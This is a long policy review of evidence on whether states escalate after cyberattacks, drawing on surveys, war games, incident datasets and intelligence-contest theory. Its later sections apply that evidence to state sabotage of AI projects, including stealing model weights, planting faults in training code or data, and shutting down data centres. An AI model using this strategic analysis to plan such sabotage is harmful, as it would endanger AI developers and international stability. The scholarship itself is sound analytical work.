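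Sukin and Hedgecock studied 735 cadets at the US Military Academy at West Point, rather than the public. Most of the cadets would soon be army officers. They read about an attack on US forces in Somalia that caused casualties among four soldiers and eight civilians. Versions of the scenario varied the attacker (the Iranian army, Iranian-sponsored insurgents, or insurgents with no known sponsor) and whether the attack was cyber or armed. When the attack was easier to deny, the cadets were more likely to choose an escalatory response, but the responses they chose were less intense.

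Some cadets were willing to answer a cyberattack with physical force, which is a useful correction to the firebreak thesis. However, the first part of the result depends partly on how the researchers defined escalation. They counted an armed response to a cyberattack as escalation, but not an armed response to an armed attack. A cadet who wanted to bomb Iran in every version of the story would therefore count as escalating after a cyberattack by the Iranian army, but not after an armed attack.

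### Simulated crises

Jensen and Valeriano presented participants from the United States, Russia and Israel with a simulated crisis and a range of responses. At a 2020 event covered by the defence news outlet C4ISRNET, Jensen said that players had used cyber operations to manage a dangerous situation and keep it from escalating.

In a simulation of this kind, 400 people received a briefing on a confrontation between two nuclear-armed states, Green and Purple. More than half were students, 100 were in the military and 40 worked on foreign policy in government. About three quarters were US citizens. The simulation varied whether the rival seemed to be using cyber operations already and whether participants had cyber options of their own.

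Only 20 of the 400 participants initially wanted to escalate. Signs of hostile cyber activity did not make them more inclined to do so. Of the 200 who saw such signs, 8 wanted to escalate, compared with 12 of the 200 who saw none. Having cyber options seemed to moderate participants' final responses. With those options, 59 of 200 chose a package of measures with an above-average escalation score, compared with 89 of 200 without them.

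Jensen and Valeriano gave each cyber option the same escalation score as a conventional counterpart, but a rival might not have seen them as equal. If Purple regarded a hack as worse than the naval exercise it replaced, Green's apparently moderate choice could have led to inadvertent escalation. The simulation ended before this could be tested. The hostile cyber activity also didn't destroy anything Green was relying on for its future.

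Jensen had already reported similar restraint with David Banks in The Monkey Cage (2018), a political science blog. In their game *Island Intercept*, military officers and students played China or the United States in a dispute in the South China Sea. They often tried to calm the crisis and rarely launched offensive cyber operations. In a survey version with 800 people recruited online, 52 percent chose to de-escalate, 30 percent chose minor diplomatic or economic escalation and 18 percent chose offensive cyber operations. This reluctance is surprising if people see hacking as a mild alternative to force.

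### War games in which players chose whether to hack

More senior players showed the same reluctance. From 2011 to 2016 the US Naval War College ran crisis games with 150 to 200 American government experts and senior leaders, who could use any instrument of national power. Schneider later analysed six of the games. The adversary, the intensity of the crisis and the design of the cyber weapons varied, but in five of them, players launched offensive cyber operations only after attacking with conventional weapons. They worried that a cyberattack could "lead to nuclear war", as Fischerkeller recounts, and one explained that cyber was "different psychologically".

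These players did distinguish between cyber and conventional weapons, but they considered cyber weapons more dangerous. They repeatedly gave fear of escalation as their reason for waiting, though they may also have had another. A cyber weapon often works only once, because the victim then finds and repairs the weakness, so a player might sensibly save it for a war.

In *Hacking Nuclear Stability*, Schneider, Schechter and Shaffer (2023) later studied cyberattacks on the systems through which leaders control nuclear forces. They divided 580 players into 115 teams, each acting as the cabinet of a nuclear-armed state in a territorial dispute with an equally strong neighbour. Some teams had an exploit that would let them hack the neighbour's nuclear command system and probably prevent a launch, some learned that the neighbour could do this to them, some were in both positions, and some were in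 neither. All teams then faced a limited incursion and, in a separate scenario, a full invasion.

No team used nuclear weapons in the first scenario. In the invasion scenario, 21 percent of the teams with only the exploit used them, compared with 11 percent of those with both the exploit and the vulnerability. None of the other teams did, including those with only the vulnerability. The groups were small. If they were about equal in size, 21 percent was roughly six teams. Many strategists had predicted that the vulnerable teams would be the most dangerous, because a state that fears losing control of its nuclear weapons has a reason to use them early. But players with only the vulnerability often said it had made them more cautious, since they doubted their own weapons would work.

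Despite this caution, some vulnerable teams planned to let lower-ranking commanders launch nuclear weapons, or to automate the launch, so that a hack could not disarm them. One team ordered its commanders to retaliate with nuclear weapons after any successful attack on the command system, and planned to tell the neighbour it had done so. A victim that does not retaliate can therefore still make a later war more likely. A government that caught a rival inside its AI project's computers might likewise not retaliate, but loosen controls that had kept its forces safe.

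Of the teams that had the exploit and no vulnerability, 45 percent used the exploit in the first scenario and 82 percent in the second. Across all the teams, 40 percent hacked military targets in the first scenario, when most were still relying on diplomacy, sanctions and defensive preparations. In the Naval War College games, by contrast, hacking almost always came after bombing. The later players may have been less afraid of cyber weapons, or they may have been more tempted by this one because the researchers had told them it had a high probability of success.

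### Three deadly attacks on the United States

The games that put players closest to a victim's position come from the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a Washington think tank. In the games described in *A Playbook for Winning the Cyber War* (Harding, Dickson and Pusztaszeri, 2025), experts from government, industry and research played the president's cabinet after a cyberattack had killed people in the United States. Each game had a different attacker, which struck while it was threatening or fighting a neighbour, or while war was spreading in its region. At the end, the researchers asked the players whether the United States was at war.

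| Attacker | Target | Deaths | Confidence in attribution | "At war" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Russia | Electricity grid | A few, indirectly | Very low | 6 of 10 |
| China | Chicago's water supply | Tens | Low | 9 of 11 |
| Iran | Hoover Dam | Thousands | High | 8 of 9 |

Twenty-three of the 30 players thought the United States was at war, which is hard to reconcile with a strong firebreak. In the Iran game, players almost immediately called for military strikes, and some discussed overthrowing the Iranian government. So experts playing American leaders were willing to respond to a cyberattack with military force when it had killed thousands of people and they knew who was responsible.

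Against Russia and China, the players were much more careful. They talked about avoiding a third world war, and in the Russia game they considered measures such as moving an aircraft carrier or sending more troops to Poland. In the China game, some wanted a severe response "in the cyber world, and nothing more", while others asked whether Beijing would treat an attack on Chinese infrastructure as a reason for direct war. Players prepared for military action mainly because China was blockading Taiwan. "Taiwan" appears 50 times in the transcript and "Chicago" 11 times. The researchers judged that the players would not have considered the blockade, the disruption of military communications or the poisoning alone enough for war.

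Nuclear weapons, rather than a cyber firebreak, may have kept the players from striking Russia and China. But Harding and colleagues point out that the weakest adversary's attack was also the deadliest and the one attributed with the most certainty. With one game per attacker, nobody can separate the effects of nuclear weapons, deadliness and attribution. The researchers would like to run 30 or 40 more games.

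The discussions also showed why a victim might reluctantly answer a cyberattack with armed force. Several players expected a cyber response to be too slow, too weak or too secret to satisfy the public. In the Russia game, the players with cyber expertise said that new options against Russian infrastructure would take weeks. One participant argued that Americans needed "a physical visual". If leaders feel that they must respond quickly and publicly but have no cyber operation ready, a missile strike may be their most convenient option. When asked, the players also said that the attacker's intentions mattered little to them, so a saboteur may gain little by explaining that it meant only to slow a project down.

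### Why attackers fear what victims seem to tolerate

Schneider has documented that players in the Naval War College games avoided cyberattacks because they thought them highly escalatory. Yet *Hacking back may be less risky than we thought* (Marks, 2019) quotes an article in which Schneider described an emerging consensus that cyberattacks "aren't unusually escalatory" and that the opposite might be true. If victims are so reluctant to escalate, it is unclear why experienced officials expected them to.

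They may have been wrong. The games began in 2011, when officials were warning of a "cyber Pearl Harbor" and had little experience to draw on. If so, the fear should fade as governments learn from harmless cases, and the readier use of hacking in the nuclear command games is consistent with this. This explanation would also suit advocates of sabotage, because it implies that attackers mostly imagine the danger.

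Another possible explanation is that players and survey respondents had different attacks in mind. The players were in a military crisis and were thinking about hacking the forces of a country they might soon have to fight. Many of the respondents who favoured restraint were judging a theft or a damaged power plant in peacetime. Both groups could be right about the attacks they considered. The CSIS games support this explanation, since restraint disappeared in the one game that combined mass death, clear blame and a weaker enemy.

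*Can Cyber Operations Be Deterred?* (Booth and Reddie, 2026) reports a result that fits either explanation. In *Tantalus*, a war game played 394 times by 1,090 people, players chose an action and could change it after hearing any threats from their opponents. Threats stopped planned cyberattacks about as often as planned conventional attacks, but players used threats far less often against cyberattacks. They seemed to accept hacking as inevitable. A potential victim's silence is therefore poor evidence that it would tolerate an attack, and a state planning to sabotage an AI project might get no warning before doing something the victim would not tolerate.

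The surveys could also make planners more willing to attack provocative targets. Fear of escalation may have protected those targets so far, and nobody has tested whether victims would show restraint if they were attacked.

### Whose reactions the evidence describes

Survey experiments are good at isolating causes because researchers randomly assign respondents to read about a hack or a bombing. With a large sample, a difference between the groups' answers is unlikely to be due to chance. But the respondents spend only a few minutes on an imaginary event, and they do not command any forces. Public opinion matters because it can push leaders towards retaliation or make it easier for them to avoid it. Many Americans would hear about AI sabotage only if their government told them, so leaders might decide how to respond before the public had any opinion.

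War games have people with relevant experience argue for hours, much as a cabinet would. This makes them more realistic, but they usually have fewer participants and less experimental control. The U.S. Naval War College's *Navy Private Sector Critical Infrastructure War Game Report* (2017) warns that games are "a moment in time with a small sample of the population". The nuclear command games are a partial exception, because Schneider and colleagues randomly assigned teams to conditions and ran the same scenario many times. But only 15 percent of the players in those games called themselves cyber experts, and 18 percent were students or at the start of their careers.

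Nearly all of this evidence comes from the United States and friendly countries. Shandler and colleagues surveyed Americans, Britons and Israelis. The cadets were American, as were the officials in the Naval War College games. In the nuclear command games, 71 percent of the players were American, and the foreign venues were in Thailand, Norway and Argentina. Jensen and Valeriano's Russian participants are an exception, but none of these researchers describes a group of Chinese officials or officers.

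In *Island Intercept*, a mix of officers and students played China, and they preferred to gather intelligence and wait. Their choices show what they expected from Beijing, which may be accurate but is not a measurement of how Chinese leaders behave. In the CSIS game, the researchers wrote China's moves in advance, and the players only decided how Washington should respond. There is thus some imperfect evidence of how the United States would react to Chinese sabotage, but the evidence of how China's leaders would react to American sabotage consists mostly of outsiders' guesses.

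## The view of cyber conflict as an intelligence contest

Surveys and war games record how people react to one hack at a time, so they don't explain why rival states hack each other for decades without fighting over it. One explanation is that most hacking is a new form of espionage, and states have long tolerated each other's spies. Joshua Rovner, a political scientist and former visiting scholar at the US National Security Agency and US Cyber Command, is a leading advocate of this view. In *Cyber War as an Intelligence Contest* (2019), he argues that theories of force and war are a poor guide to hacking because most of it has little to do with force.

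### Why states put up with spies

In Rovner's account, rivals in an intelligence contest compete in five ways:

- They race to collect more and better information.
- They race to exploit it, for instance by copying a weapon from stolen designs.
- They secretly try to undermine each other's morale, institutions and alliances.
- They disable each other's capabilities through sabotage.
- They put assets in place that could gather intelligence if war came.

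In a military contest, states display their forces to deter enemies, and if the balance of strength is still unclear, they can settle it by fighting. An intelligence contest, by contrast, is secret, has no natural end and seldom has a clear winner.

Threats do little to deter espionage because nobody expects a state to use violence to stop it. Rovner (2020), in *The Intelligence Contest in Cyberspace*, thinks this is probably why small states have spied on large ones for centuries.

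Victims also have their own spying to protect. In *Policy Roundtable* by Chesney, Smeets and colleagues, a debate in the *Texas National Security Review*, Michael Warner, the historian of US Cyber Command, describes how rivals tolerate each other's spying within unspoken limits. Each side suspects the other of spying, but ending it altogether would mean giving up its own stolen secrets or living in constant vigilance. During the Cold War, according to Rovner, American and Soviet intelligence officers expected each other to use aggressive counterintelligence, but not against their families. A service that broke such a rule risked a diplomatic row that would do more harm than the information was worth.

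The theory therefore predicts constant hacking, because threats can't stop it, but little escalation, because both sides want to keep hacking. Rovner adds that states may tacitly accept each other's covert campaigns as a safer substitute for war. A leader under pressure to act in a crisis might prefer a hack to an air strike.

The lack of armed retaliation fits this theory but also several others. Rovner offers a more specific test. If states are starting to follow shared rules of the game, damaging attacks should become rare, and attackers should tailor their malware so that it doesn't spread to other systems. The incident data up to 2020 give this mixed support, since the most severe attacks stayed rare but moderately severe ones made up a growing share of incidents.

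### How secrecy lets both sides hold back

States sometimes ignore acts far worse than espionage. From late 1950 until the spring of 1953, Soviet pilots and anti-aircraft crews secretly fought American aircraft over Korea. The political scientist John Schuessler recounts in *Roundtable 11-18 on Secret Wars* (Goddard, 2020), a set of reviews, that Moscow deployed an estimated 40,000 to 70,000 people, who shot down 1,097 enemy aircraft according to Soviet records. American intelligence soon found out, but the US government kept quiet.

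In *Secret wars*, Austin Carson explains this silence as a way to keep a war limited. If Americans had learned that Soviet pilots were killing their airmen, many would have demanded retaliation, and the president would have found it harder to refuse. Each government could also see the other hiding the clashes and infer that it, too, wanted to keep the war small. In a 2019 interview with E-International Relations, Carson adds that a state that exposes a rival's breach of the limits signals that it doesn't care much about those limits itself. According to Schuessler, the theory got both the outcome and the reasons right in 12 of the 16 interventions Carson studied.

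The same could happen with hacking. A government that found foreign code in an AI company's network could remove it, complain privately and hack back without announcing anything. This would often be easier to hide than an air war, since the public may have nothing to see.

Korea is impressive evidence because people were dying, but the superpowers were fighting over somebody else's country. Schuessler objects that states wage secret wars when they can accept losing, and that this logic would not apply to a war between the United States and China over Taiwan. In his reply in the same collection, Carson stresses that leaders can lose control of a cycle of retaliation, but he does not address Taiwan. He also limits the theory to wars already under way, and told E-International Relations that states often have other reasons for secrecy in peacetime. The theory would therefore not cover a Taiwan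 crisis in which nobody had yet fired a shot.

Silence also requires everyone who knows to cooperate. The Americans who knew about the Soviet pilots were presumably mostly soldiers and officials. If an AI company were sabotaged, the people who knew would include engineers, investors, suppliers and outside security firms, and a government controls none of these completely. An antivirus firm in Belarus discovered Stuxnet. If silence holds, it may encourage the attacker. Carson calls this a moral hazard, because a state that expects no exposure has less reason to stay out of a conflict.

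### Why most hacks do little damage

A victim finds it easier to hold back when a hack has done little harm. Lennart Maschmeyer, in *The Subversive Trilemma*, an article from 2021, argues that most hacks do little harm because of how hacking works. The attacker secretly exploits flaws in somebody else's system and makes that system do the damage. Maschmeyer calls this subversion, and judges its effectiveness by three things:

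- **Speed** is the time from the start of an operation until it has an effect.
- **Intensity** combines how badly each target suffers with how many targets there are.
- **Control** is the attacker's command of the hacked system and of the effects.

Improving a cyber operation's speed, damage or precision tends to make the other two worse. An attacker in a hurry has less time to study the target and makes more mistakes, so the victim is more likely to notice, or the damage is more likely to hit the wrong systems. To do more harm, the attacker has to get deeper into a system or into more systems, which gives more people a chance to discover the intrusion. A precise attack takes longer to prepare and is usually smaller. *The Subversive Trilemma in Cyber Conflict and Beyond* (Maschmeyer 2022) points out that a weapon such as a bomb keeps its destructive power even if the victim knows it is coming,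 whereas a victim who discovers a hack can delete the code and repair the flaw.

Maschmeyer tested the theory on five Russian operations against Ukraine. Two of them, both in 2017, are useful to compare because the same hackers used largely the same code. They developed NotPetya in six months and let it spread automatically, which took it far beyond Ukraine. They spent twelve months on its successor, BadRabbit, made the damage reversible and relied on victims to click on a fake software update. BadRabbit hit only about 200 targets and achieved nothing of strategic value. Although the hackers had been more careful, 65 percent of the victims were in Russia.

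Five operations by one state against another are a narrow basis for a general law. The trade-off may also depend partly on how states organise their hackers. An article in War on the Rocks attributes US Cyber Command's slowness to a structure inherited from the National Security Agency rather than to technology. If that is right, the United States could become faster without giving up as much intensity or control.

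The trade-off can explain why cyber conflict has been mild even if victims are not especially tolerant. Maschmeyer considers it a more likely explanation than tacit rules between states. If so, the restraint seen so far has mostly been in response to weak attacks.

Attackers might also accept more risk if they had more to gain. Jason Healey (2022), a former Pentagon cyber specialist, criticised Maschmeyer's conclusion that cyber operations have limited value, arguing in part that states had not yet been willing to risk more for larger gains. Maschmeyer replied that aiming for bigger effects worsens the trade-off, so hacking becomes less attractive as a state's goals become more important and urgent.

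But this reply leaves out an exception from the 2021 article. Maschmeyer wrote there that cyber operations might be worth trying despite their poor odds when nuclear-armed equals, such as the United States and China, expect to fight eventually. Nuclear weapons make open force too dangerous, and a state that believes it is losing may accept an operation it can't fully control. Maschmeyer warned that sabotage of military assets in such a rivalry could cause inadvertent escalation. Maschmeyer also argued that hacking can shift the balance of power only slightly, and a slight shift matters most when the rivals are closely matched. In a close AI race, a state might think sabotage worthwhile even if it delayed its rival by only a few weeks.

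### Cumulative gains and persistent engagement

Michael Fischerkeller, who objected to applying findings from ordinary competition to crises, also thinks the intelligence-contest view underrates what hacking can achieve. He and Harknett argue that computer networks keep all states in constant contact, so each can always find weaknesses in the others. A state that doesn't keep exploiting its rivals' weaknesses and repairing its own will fall behind. In their view, states advance through faits accomplis, limited gains that an attacker keeps because the victim doesn't notice the loss, or can't or won't respond. Each gain may be minor, but a long campaign can shift the balance of power.

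Their best example is North Korea, which faces severe international sanctions. A United Nations panel estimated in 2019 that it had raised $2 billion for its weapons programmes, partly by hacking banks and cryptocurrency exchanges. US Cyber Command's doctrine of persistent engagement, adopted in 2018, relies on a similar idea of cumulative effect. Under this doctrine, the command continually contests rivals in networks outside the United States.

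Warner adds that the scale of hacking has changed its nature. Secrecy used to keep covert action small, but in 2016 Russia's Internet Research Agency could reach millions of Americans through social media. Jon Lindsay, another contributor to the roundtable, answers that scale creates more opportunities for deception without changing its logic. He also suspects that Cyber Command describes spying in military terms because this helps it win money and independence. Even if he is right, that wouldn't make the argument about cumulative gains wrong.

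Rovner's essay in the roundtable defines an intelligence contest to include using stolen information to change the balance of capabilities, so Chinese theft of industrial secrets fits the theory. In Rovner's view, such operations differ from older espionage "in degree, not kind". Stealing a design is also easier than using it, and China has had mixed results in turning stolen information into military strength. On persistent engagement, Rovner writes that no formula can predict when a rival's irritation will become intolerable, and that the effects of hacking are hard to separate from those of other policies.

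This reply is good on classification but weaker on North Korea, which can spend stolen money without reverse-engineering anything. It also doesn't explain why victims would tolerate a series of losses that was weakening them. Fischerkeller and Harknett think victims tolerate them because attackers deliberately avoid operations that could justify an armed response. They agree with Rovner that escalation is unusual, and disagree mainly about why.

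For AI sabotage, the reason matters more than the agreement, because a victim may let many small losses pass when none is worth a war, but a single operation against a decisive project could do as much damage as years of small losses. The roundtable's contributors returned to the subject in *Deter, Disrupt, or Deceive*, a book edited by Chesney and Smeets. According to RUSI's *On the Promises and Consequences of the Intelligence Contest in Cyberspace*, the book is not meant to settle the dispute.

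### Whether tolerance of spies extends to saboteurs

Sabotage is on Rovner's list, but it fits awkwardly. His 2019 essay includes sabotage of a rival's capabilities in general. In the roundtable, he narrows this to the rival's *intelligence* capabilities, which would exclude most AI companies. Yet he still gives the attacks on Iran's uranium enrichment plant and on the oil company Saudi Aramco as examples. RUSI notes that some people would use the word "intelligence" only for collecting and analysing information.

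Poznansky (2021), in *Covert Action, Espionage, and the Intelligence Contest in Cyberspace*, would divide most of the list into espionage and covert action. Espionage is collecting and exploiting information. Covert action, which includes undermining a rival's morale and sabotaging its systems, aims to cause an effect while the sponsor can plausibly deny involvement. A government finds it awkward to punish espionage because its own agencies will keep spying. It has more options against covert action, such as exposing the attacker or bargaining quietly over what is acceptable. Poznansky warns that leaders who treat covert action as espionage may hold back when they should be more assertive. The incident data support the distinction, since victims retaliate in cyberspace more often after destructive operations than after espionage.

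The distinction has limits. Washington has carried out sabotage too, so it can't object purely on principle, and governments overlooked even lethal covert action in Korea. But they did so because they feared a larger war, whereas they tolerate espionage because it is normal and useful to them. A leader who feared losing a decisive project more than war would not have that reason to overlook sabotage.

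Rovner allows for part of this. He argues that an attack on critical infrastructure, such as a power grid, would invite a "ferocious response", and that states can therefore deter it. He also notes in the same essay that the great powers seemed to be preparing to sabotage each other but had not gone further. The operations they have tolerated from each other were therefore mostly espionage and political interference.

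### Theft, hidden sabotage and visible sabotage

If a state stole a rival's best AI model by copying its weights, the victim would still have the model and could start training the next one. The theory predicts that the victim would respond with indictments and economic measures, as the United States has after years of Chinese espionage, and with tighter security and more spying of its own. Rovner's point that stolen secrets are hard to use is less reassuring here, because a thief with the weights and enough chips can run the model without working out how its makers built it. The loss could therefore be unusually large, but it would still be a poor reason for an air strike, which could not reliably destroy the stolen copy.

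Theft could be more dangerous if the victim mistook it for sabotage, since an intruder who can copy a model's weights may also be able to alter them. Poznansky makes a similar point about the SolarWinds hack, which appeared to be espionage but gave Russia access that it might later have used to do harm. A company that finds an intruder has to guess whether the aim was theft or sabotage, and its government may assume sabotage.

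The attacker might instead slow a training run by planting small faults in the code or data. If the company found them, Carson's theory suggests its government might keep the discovery private and retaliate in secret. By Maschmeyer's reasoning, the delay would probably be modest. The saboteur would need months to learn how the company's systems worked, and engineers would be more likely to investigate bigger faults. Small faults might still be worthwhile because, as Rovner points out, sabotage also works by making people frustrated and ready to blame each other. Engineers who no longer trusted their results could lose more time checking them than they lost to the faults.

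Hidden sabotage probably wouldn't escalate in most cases, but the risk would be higher than with theft. The victim would have better grounds for retaliation, and a leak could force its government to respond in public. The attacker also couldn't be sure how a model trained on corrupted data would behave, and the victim might release it before anyone found the problem.

An attack that shut down a data centre's power or cooling would be much harder to ignore. The government could call it a technical fault, and the attacker could deny involvement to show that its aims were limited. Carson found that states sometimes keep up such pretences even when the truth is widely known. But customers and journalists would ask questions, and each leak would make the story harder to maintain.

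Rovner's exception for critical infrastructure may not cover this case, because it depends on harm to civilians, and a data centre could fail without hurting anyone. A government that considered the AI project decisive might still respond ferociously. Lindsay argues that attribution is easier when only one or two states could have carried out an attack and the circumstances point to one of them. An attacker trying to stop a rival from finishing first would also want fast and severe effects, and by Maschmeyer's reasoning would have to give up control to get them. If the damage spread to the grid serving nearby hospitals, Rovner's exception would apply.

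Fischerkeller and Harknett's theory implies that states would normally avoid such an attack, because it might justify armed retaliation. Rovner's would imply the same if the victim treated the data centre as critical infrastructure. So both theories mainly predict that visible sabotage will be rare. If such an attack did happen, neither theory implies that the victim would respond with an air strike, but neither gives much reason to expect the victim to tolerate it as governments tolerate spying.

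## The view that restraint depends on circumstances

Nearly all the evidence for restraint comes from the three decades after the Cold War, when the major powers hardly ever used armed force against each other for any reason, so their restraint in response to hacking is not surprising. Features of cyber operations, such as their secrecy or the lack of deaths, may have kept the peace, or the period may simply have been peaceful. The incident data can't separate these explanations, because almost all the recorded operations took place when neither side expected a war.

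A government that discovered a hack in those years usually had time to investigate, and could assume that the state behind it was not about to take military action. It also had more to lose from a war than from the hack. In a militarized crisis, none of these conditions is guaranteed.

Healey and Jervis turn this objection into a theory in *The Escalation Inversion and Other Oddities of Situational Cyber Stability* (2020). (Robert Jervis was a political scientist known for studying how states misread each other.) They usually consider themselves pessimists about cyber conflict, but accept that no state has answered another state's cyberattack with physical force. They think it is more useful to ask when cyber capabilities calm a confrontation and when they inflame it, an approach they call situational cyber stability.

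### From pressure release to escalation inversion

Healey and Jervis describe four mechanisms:

- **Pressure release:** In fairly peaceful times, or when everyone involved badly wants to limit a conflict, a cyber operation gives leaders a way to respond that kills nobody.
- **Spark:** Competition in cyberspace becomes so intense that it causes a crisis.
- **Pull out the big guns:** A crisis that began for other reasons leads states to launch cyberattacks they would normally have avoided.
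- **Escalation inversion:** When war seems likely, the features that made cyber operations calming give each side a reason to strike early.

Their example of pressure release is the US–Iran confrontation of June 2019. Iran had attacked oil tankers and shot down an American drone. President Trump cancelled air strikes at the last minute because they might have caused about 150 casualties, but allowed an operation to disrupt Iranian computer systems. Iran did not respond with violence.

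They compare cyber conflict at ten-year intervals from 1988 to 2018 to show that a spark is becoming more likely. The first American cyber command, set up in 1998, had about 25 people and only defended networks. By 2018, US Cyber Command had 6,200 people in its operational units alone, and attackers had moved on from stealing files to wrecking centrifuges and causing blackouts. Misperception can contribute to this growth. According to US intelligence, Russia interfered in the 2016 election partly because Vladimir Putin believed that the Panama Papers, a leak of embarrassing financial records, were an American covert operation.

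*Operationalizing cyber conflict escalation* (Arfaoui, Engebretson and Harrath, 2026) also finds frequent escalation, in 33 of 48 eligible cases, but it counts increases within campaigns that stay below armed conflict. Findings like these support the claim that cyber conflict is getting worse, but they don't show that it will start a crisis. Thirty years of worsening attacks without an armed response could equally suggest that states can tolerate a lot.

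A crisis over territory or another issue outside cyberspace would change what states are willing to do online. Governments normally avoid cyber weapons that may not work, or save them for later. Healey and Jervis expect them to care less about such trade-offs when war seems near, and the victims of these riskier attacks to feel less need for restraint.

The escalation inversion is the most worrying part of the theory for anyone planning sabotage. Because a cyberattack is usually nonlethal and often reversible, a leader can choose it instead of an air strike in calm times, but may choose it instead of waiting in a severe crisis. A state with secret access to an enemy's network also has a reason to use it soon, because it can lose that access once the enemy expects a fight and starts looking for intruders. Each side knows that the other faces the same choice. James Miller, formerly the third-ranking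 official at the Pentagon, told Healey and Jervis that the incentives to open a war with a major attack in cyberspace and outer space "are enormous".

If leaders believe that a surprise cyberattack could cripple an enemy, they may try one, and a failed attempt could provoke much the same reaction as a success. An attack could also happen without leaders ordering it. During the Cuban missile crisis, the US Navy used depth charges to keep down Soviet submarines that carried nuclear weapons, because that was standard procedure. In a similar crisis today, many hacking teams, some under loose control, would already be inside enemy networks.

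Healey and Jervis also argue that the survey evidence optimists cite could point to a risk of escalation. Kreps and Schneider found that Americans want milder retaliation after a cyberattack than after a comparable physical one. An enemy who believes this has a reason to attack, so victims' tolerance could make cyberattacks more common and more severe until one exceeds that tolerance.

Jervis argued in 1978 that a rivalry is "doubly dangerous" when attackers have the advantage and nobody can tell attack from defence. Healey and Jervis see both problems in cyber conflict, and three more: many states and groups take part, they use their capabilities constantly instead of holding them in reserve, and even experts can't fully predict the effects. Their preliminary conclusion is that each hostile act tends to prompt a worse one. They admit that almost none of the research by either camp measures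 which actions lead to which responses.

### How many crises are in the data

The record can be direct evidence about crises only if it includes crises. Fischerkeller found none in the Dyadic Cyber Incident Dataset, whereas 23 percent of militarized disputes included one. *What Do We Know about Cyber Operations During Crises?* (Fischerkeller 2021), an earlier version of the essay for the Institute for Defense Analyses, also reports the result of a looser test used by the political scientists Russell Leng and J. David Singer. It required both sides to threaten, display or use force, and 62 percent of militarized disputes met it. Even this test would find few crises in the cyber data, because Valeriano and Maness could connect only three of their first 110 incidents to a militarized dispute of any kind.

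The figure of zero is less reliable than it looks, though. Fischerkeller cites the codebook for version 1.1 of the dataset but does not go through the disputes individually. The data he describes run from 2000 to 2014, a period that includes the hacking of Georgian websites around the 2008 war. He may have classed that episode as a war, or asked only whether a hack itself amounted to a crisis.

Later versions of the dataset weaken the finding further. Version 1.5 runs to 2016 and covers the standoff between Russia and Turkey over the downed warplane, which the International Crisis Behavior project lists as a crisis. The 23 percent figure uses that project's definition. Version 2.0 runs to 2020 and covers the American operations against Iran. An article by its creators for the Modern War Institute describes variables such as target, method and severity, but none that records whether a crisis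 was under way. The data probably cover a handful of crises, none of them between two nuclear-armed equals.

With only a handful of crisis cases, the upper-bound formula applied earlier to the whole record gives a loose limit on how often victims in a crisis retaliate with force. A dataset without crises sets no limit, because it would look the same whether those victims always retaliated with force or never did.

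| Operations during crises, none with an armed response | 95% upper bound on the rate |
|---|---|
| 0 | 100% (no limit) |
| 3 | 63% |
| 10 | 26% |
| 59 | 5% |
| 100 | 3% |

If crises were as common among the 433 incidents in version 2.0 as among militarized disputes, there would be about 100 crisis operations, and finding no escalation among them would be quite reassuring. The hundreds of operations in calmer times can't make up for the missing crisis operations unless the escalation rates in crises and in calmer times are linked. Some link is plausible, because fear of nuclear war should restrain leaders in both situations, but nobody has measured how strong it is.

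### Unclear limits, spreading damage and weak signals

Fischerkeller agrees that cyber operations rarely escalate in ordinary competition, as his theory with Harknett holds. He also has a policy to defend, since he wants the United States to use its hackers in continuous campaigns before a crisis rather than as a separate tool for managing one. He argues that a crisis is different because of three mechanisms.

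One reason restraint might fail in a crisis is that states don't know each other's limits. Governments have agreed at the United Nations that the UN Charter applies to cyber operations, but not on how it applies. In ordinary competition, states can learn by watching each other, as the United States and the Soviet Union did when they developed unwritten rules in the Cold War. In a crisis they have less time to learn, and a mistake could do far more harm. But a leader who doesn't know the other side's limits may also become more careful, so this uncertainty could make escalation either more or less likely.

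Damage can also spread beyond the target. Besides the connected power grids mentioned earlier, Fischerkeller points to networks that serve both military and commercial users, where an attack meant only for the armed forces may also hit civilians. For AI sabotage, the reverse mistake is at least as worrying. If a data centre both trained AI models and did work for the armed forces, an attack meant to delay the models could look like preparation for war.

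The third mechanism concerns attacks the attacker can undo, for instance by restoring a system it has shut down. American military doctrine suggests that reversible effects may carry a lower risk of retaliation. The scholars Herbert Lin and Max Smeets add that an opponent may give way more readily if it knows doing so will restore what it has lost. Fischerkeller and Harknett themselves recommended reversible operations for ordinary competition.

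Fischerkeller argues that reversibility is a drawback in a crisis. He draws on Thomas Schelling, an economist who studied bargaining under the threat of war and argued that the advantage often goes to the side that leaves its opponent the "last clear chance" to avoid disaster. A state that openly uses an attack it can undo keeps that chance for itself. Its opponent may conclude that the state is looking for a way to back down, and push harder. Fischerkeller thinks this is especially likely in a crisis over Taiwan because China, according to the former Pentagon official Michèle Flournoy, strongly believes that the United States is in decline.

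But reversible acts don't always look weak. President Kennedy could have lifted the 1962 naval blockade of Cuba at any time, yet Soviet captains still had to choose between turning back and risking a clash. The argument also applies only if the victim knows that the attacker can undo the damage, and a victim of hidden sabotage wouldn't know that. If the sabotage were visible, temporarily shutting down a data centre might look half-hearted, while destroying its chips would give the victim a stronger reason to retaliate.

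### Cyber operations as a way out of a crisis

Jensen and Valeriano reach nearly the opposite conclusion in the Atlantic Council's *What Do We Know About Cyber Escalation?* (2019). They argue that cyber operations have tended to give great powers "offramps", or ways to respond in a crisis without using military force. They draw on the incident record and on their simulated crisis, this version of which produced 2,993 usable answers from Americans, Russians and Israelis. Only 10 percent of the Americans, 16 percent of the Russians and 6 percent of the Israelis wanted to escalate.

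Some of the answers suggest that people will use cyber options in place of force. Among Americans who wanted a proportional response, 110 chose a show of military force when they had no cyber options, but only 66 did when they had some. *How Cyber Operations can Reduce Escalation Pressures* (Jensen, Valeriano and Whitt, 2024) reports the same pattern in experimental war games. Players with cyber options behaved less aggressively because they used those options in place of conventional moves.

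This is good evidence about the state that chooses the operation, but it doesn't show how the other state would react. As Fischerkeller explains, participants first said whether they wanted to de-escalate, respond proportionally or escalate, then picked from a menu that the researchers had already sorted into those three categories. People who wanted to calm the crisis chose options that the researchers had labelled as calming, and there was no rival who might have seen those options differently. Valeriano and Jensen (2019), in *How cyber operations can help manage crisis escalation with Iran*, concede that how an opponent would see such moves remains an open question.

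The order of the questions also undermines the smaller claim that cyber options made the Russians keener to de-escalate. About 53 percent of the Russians with cyber options wanted to de-escalate, compared with 49 percent of those without. Chance could easily produce that gap, and according to Fischerkeller, the participants had not yet seen their options when they answered.

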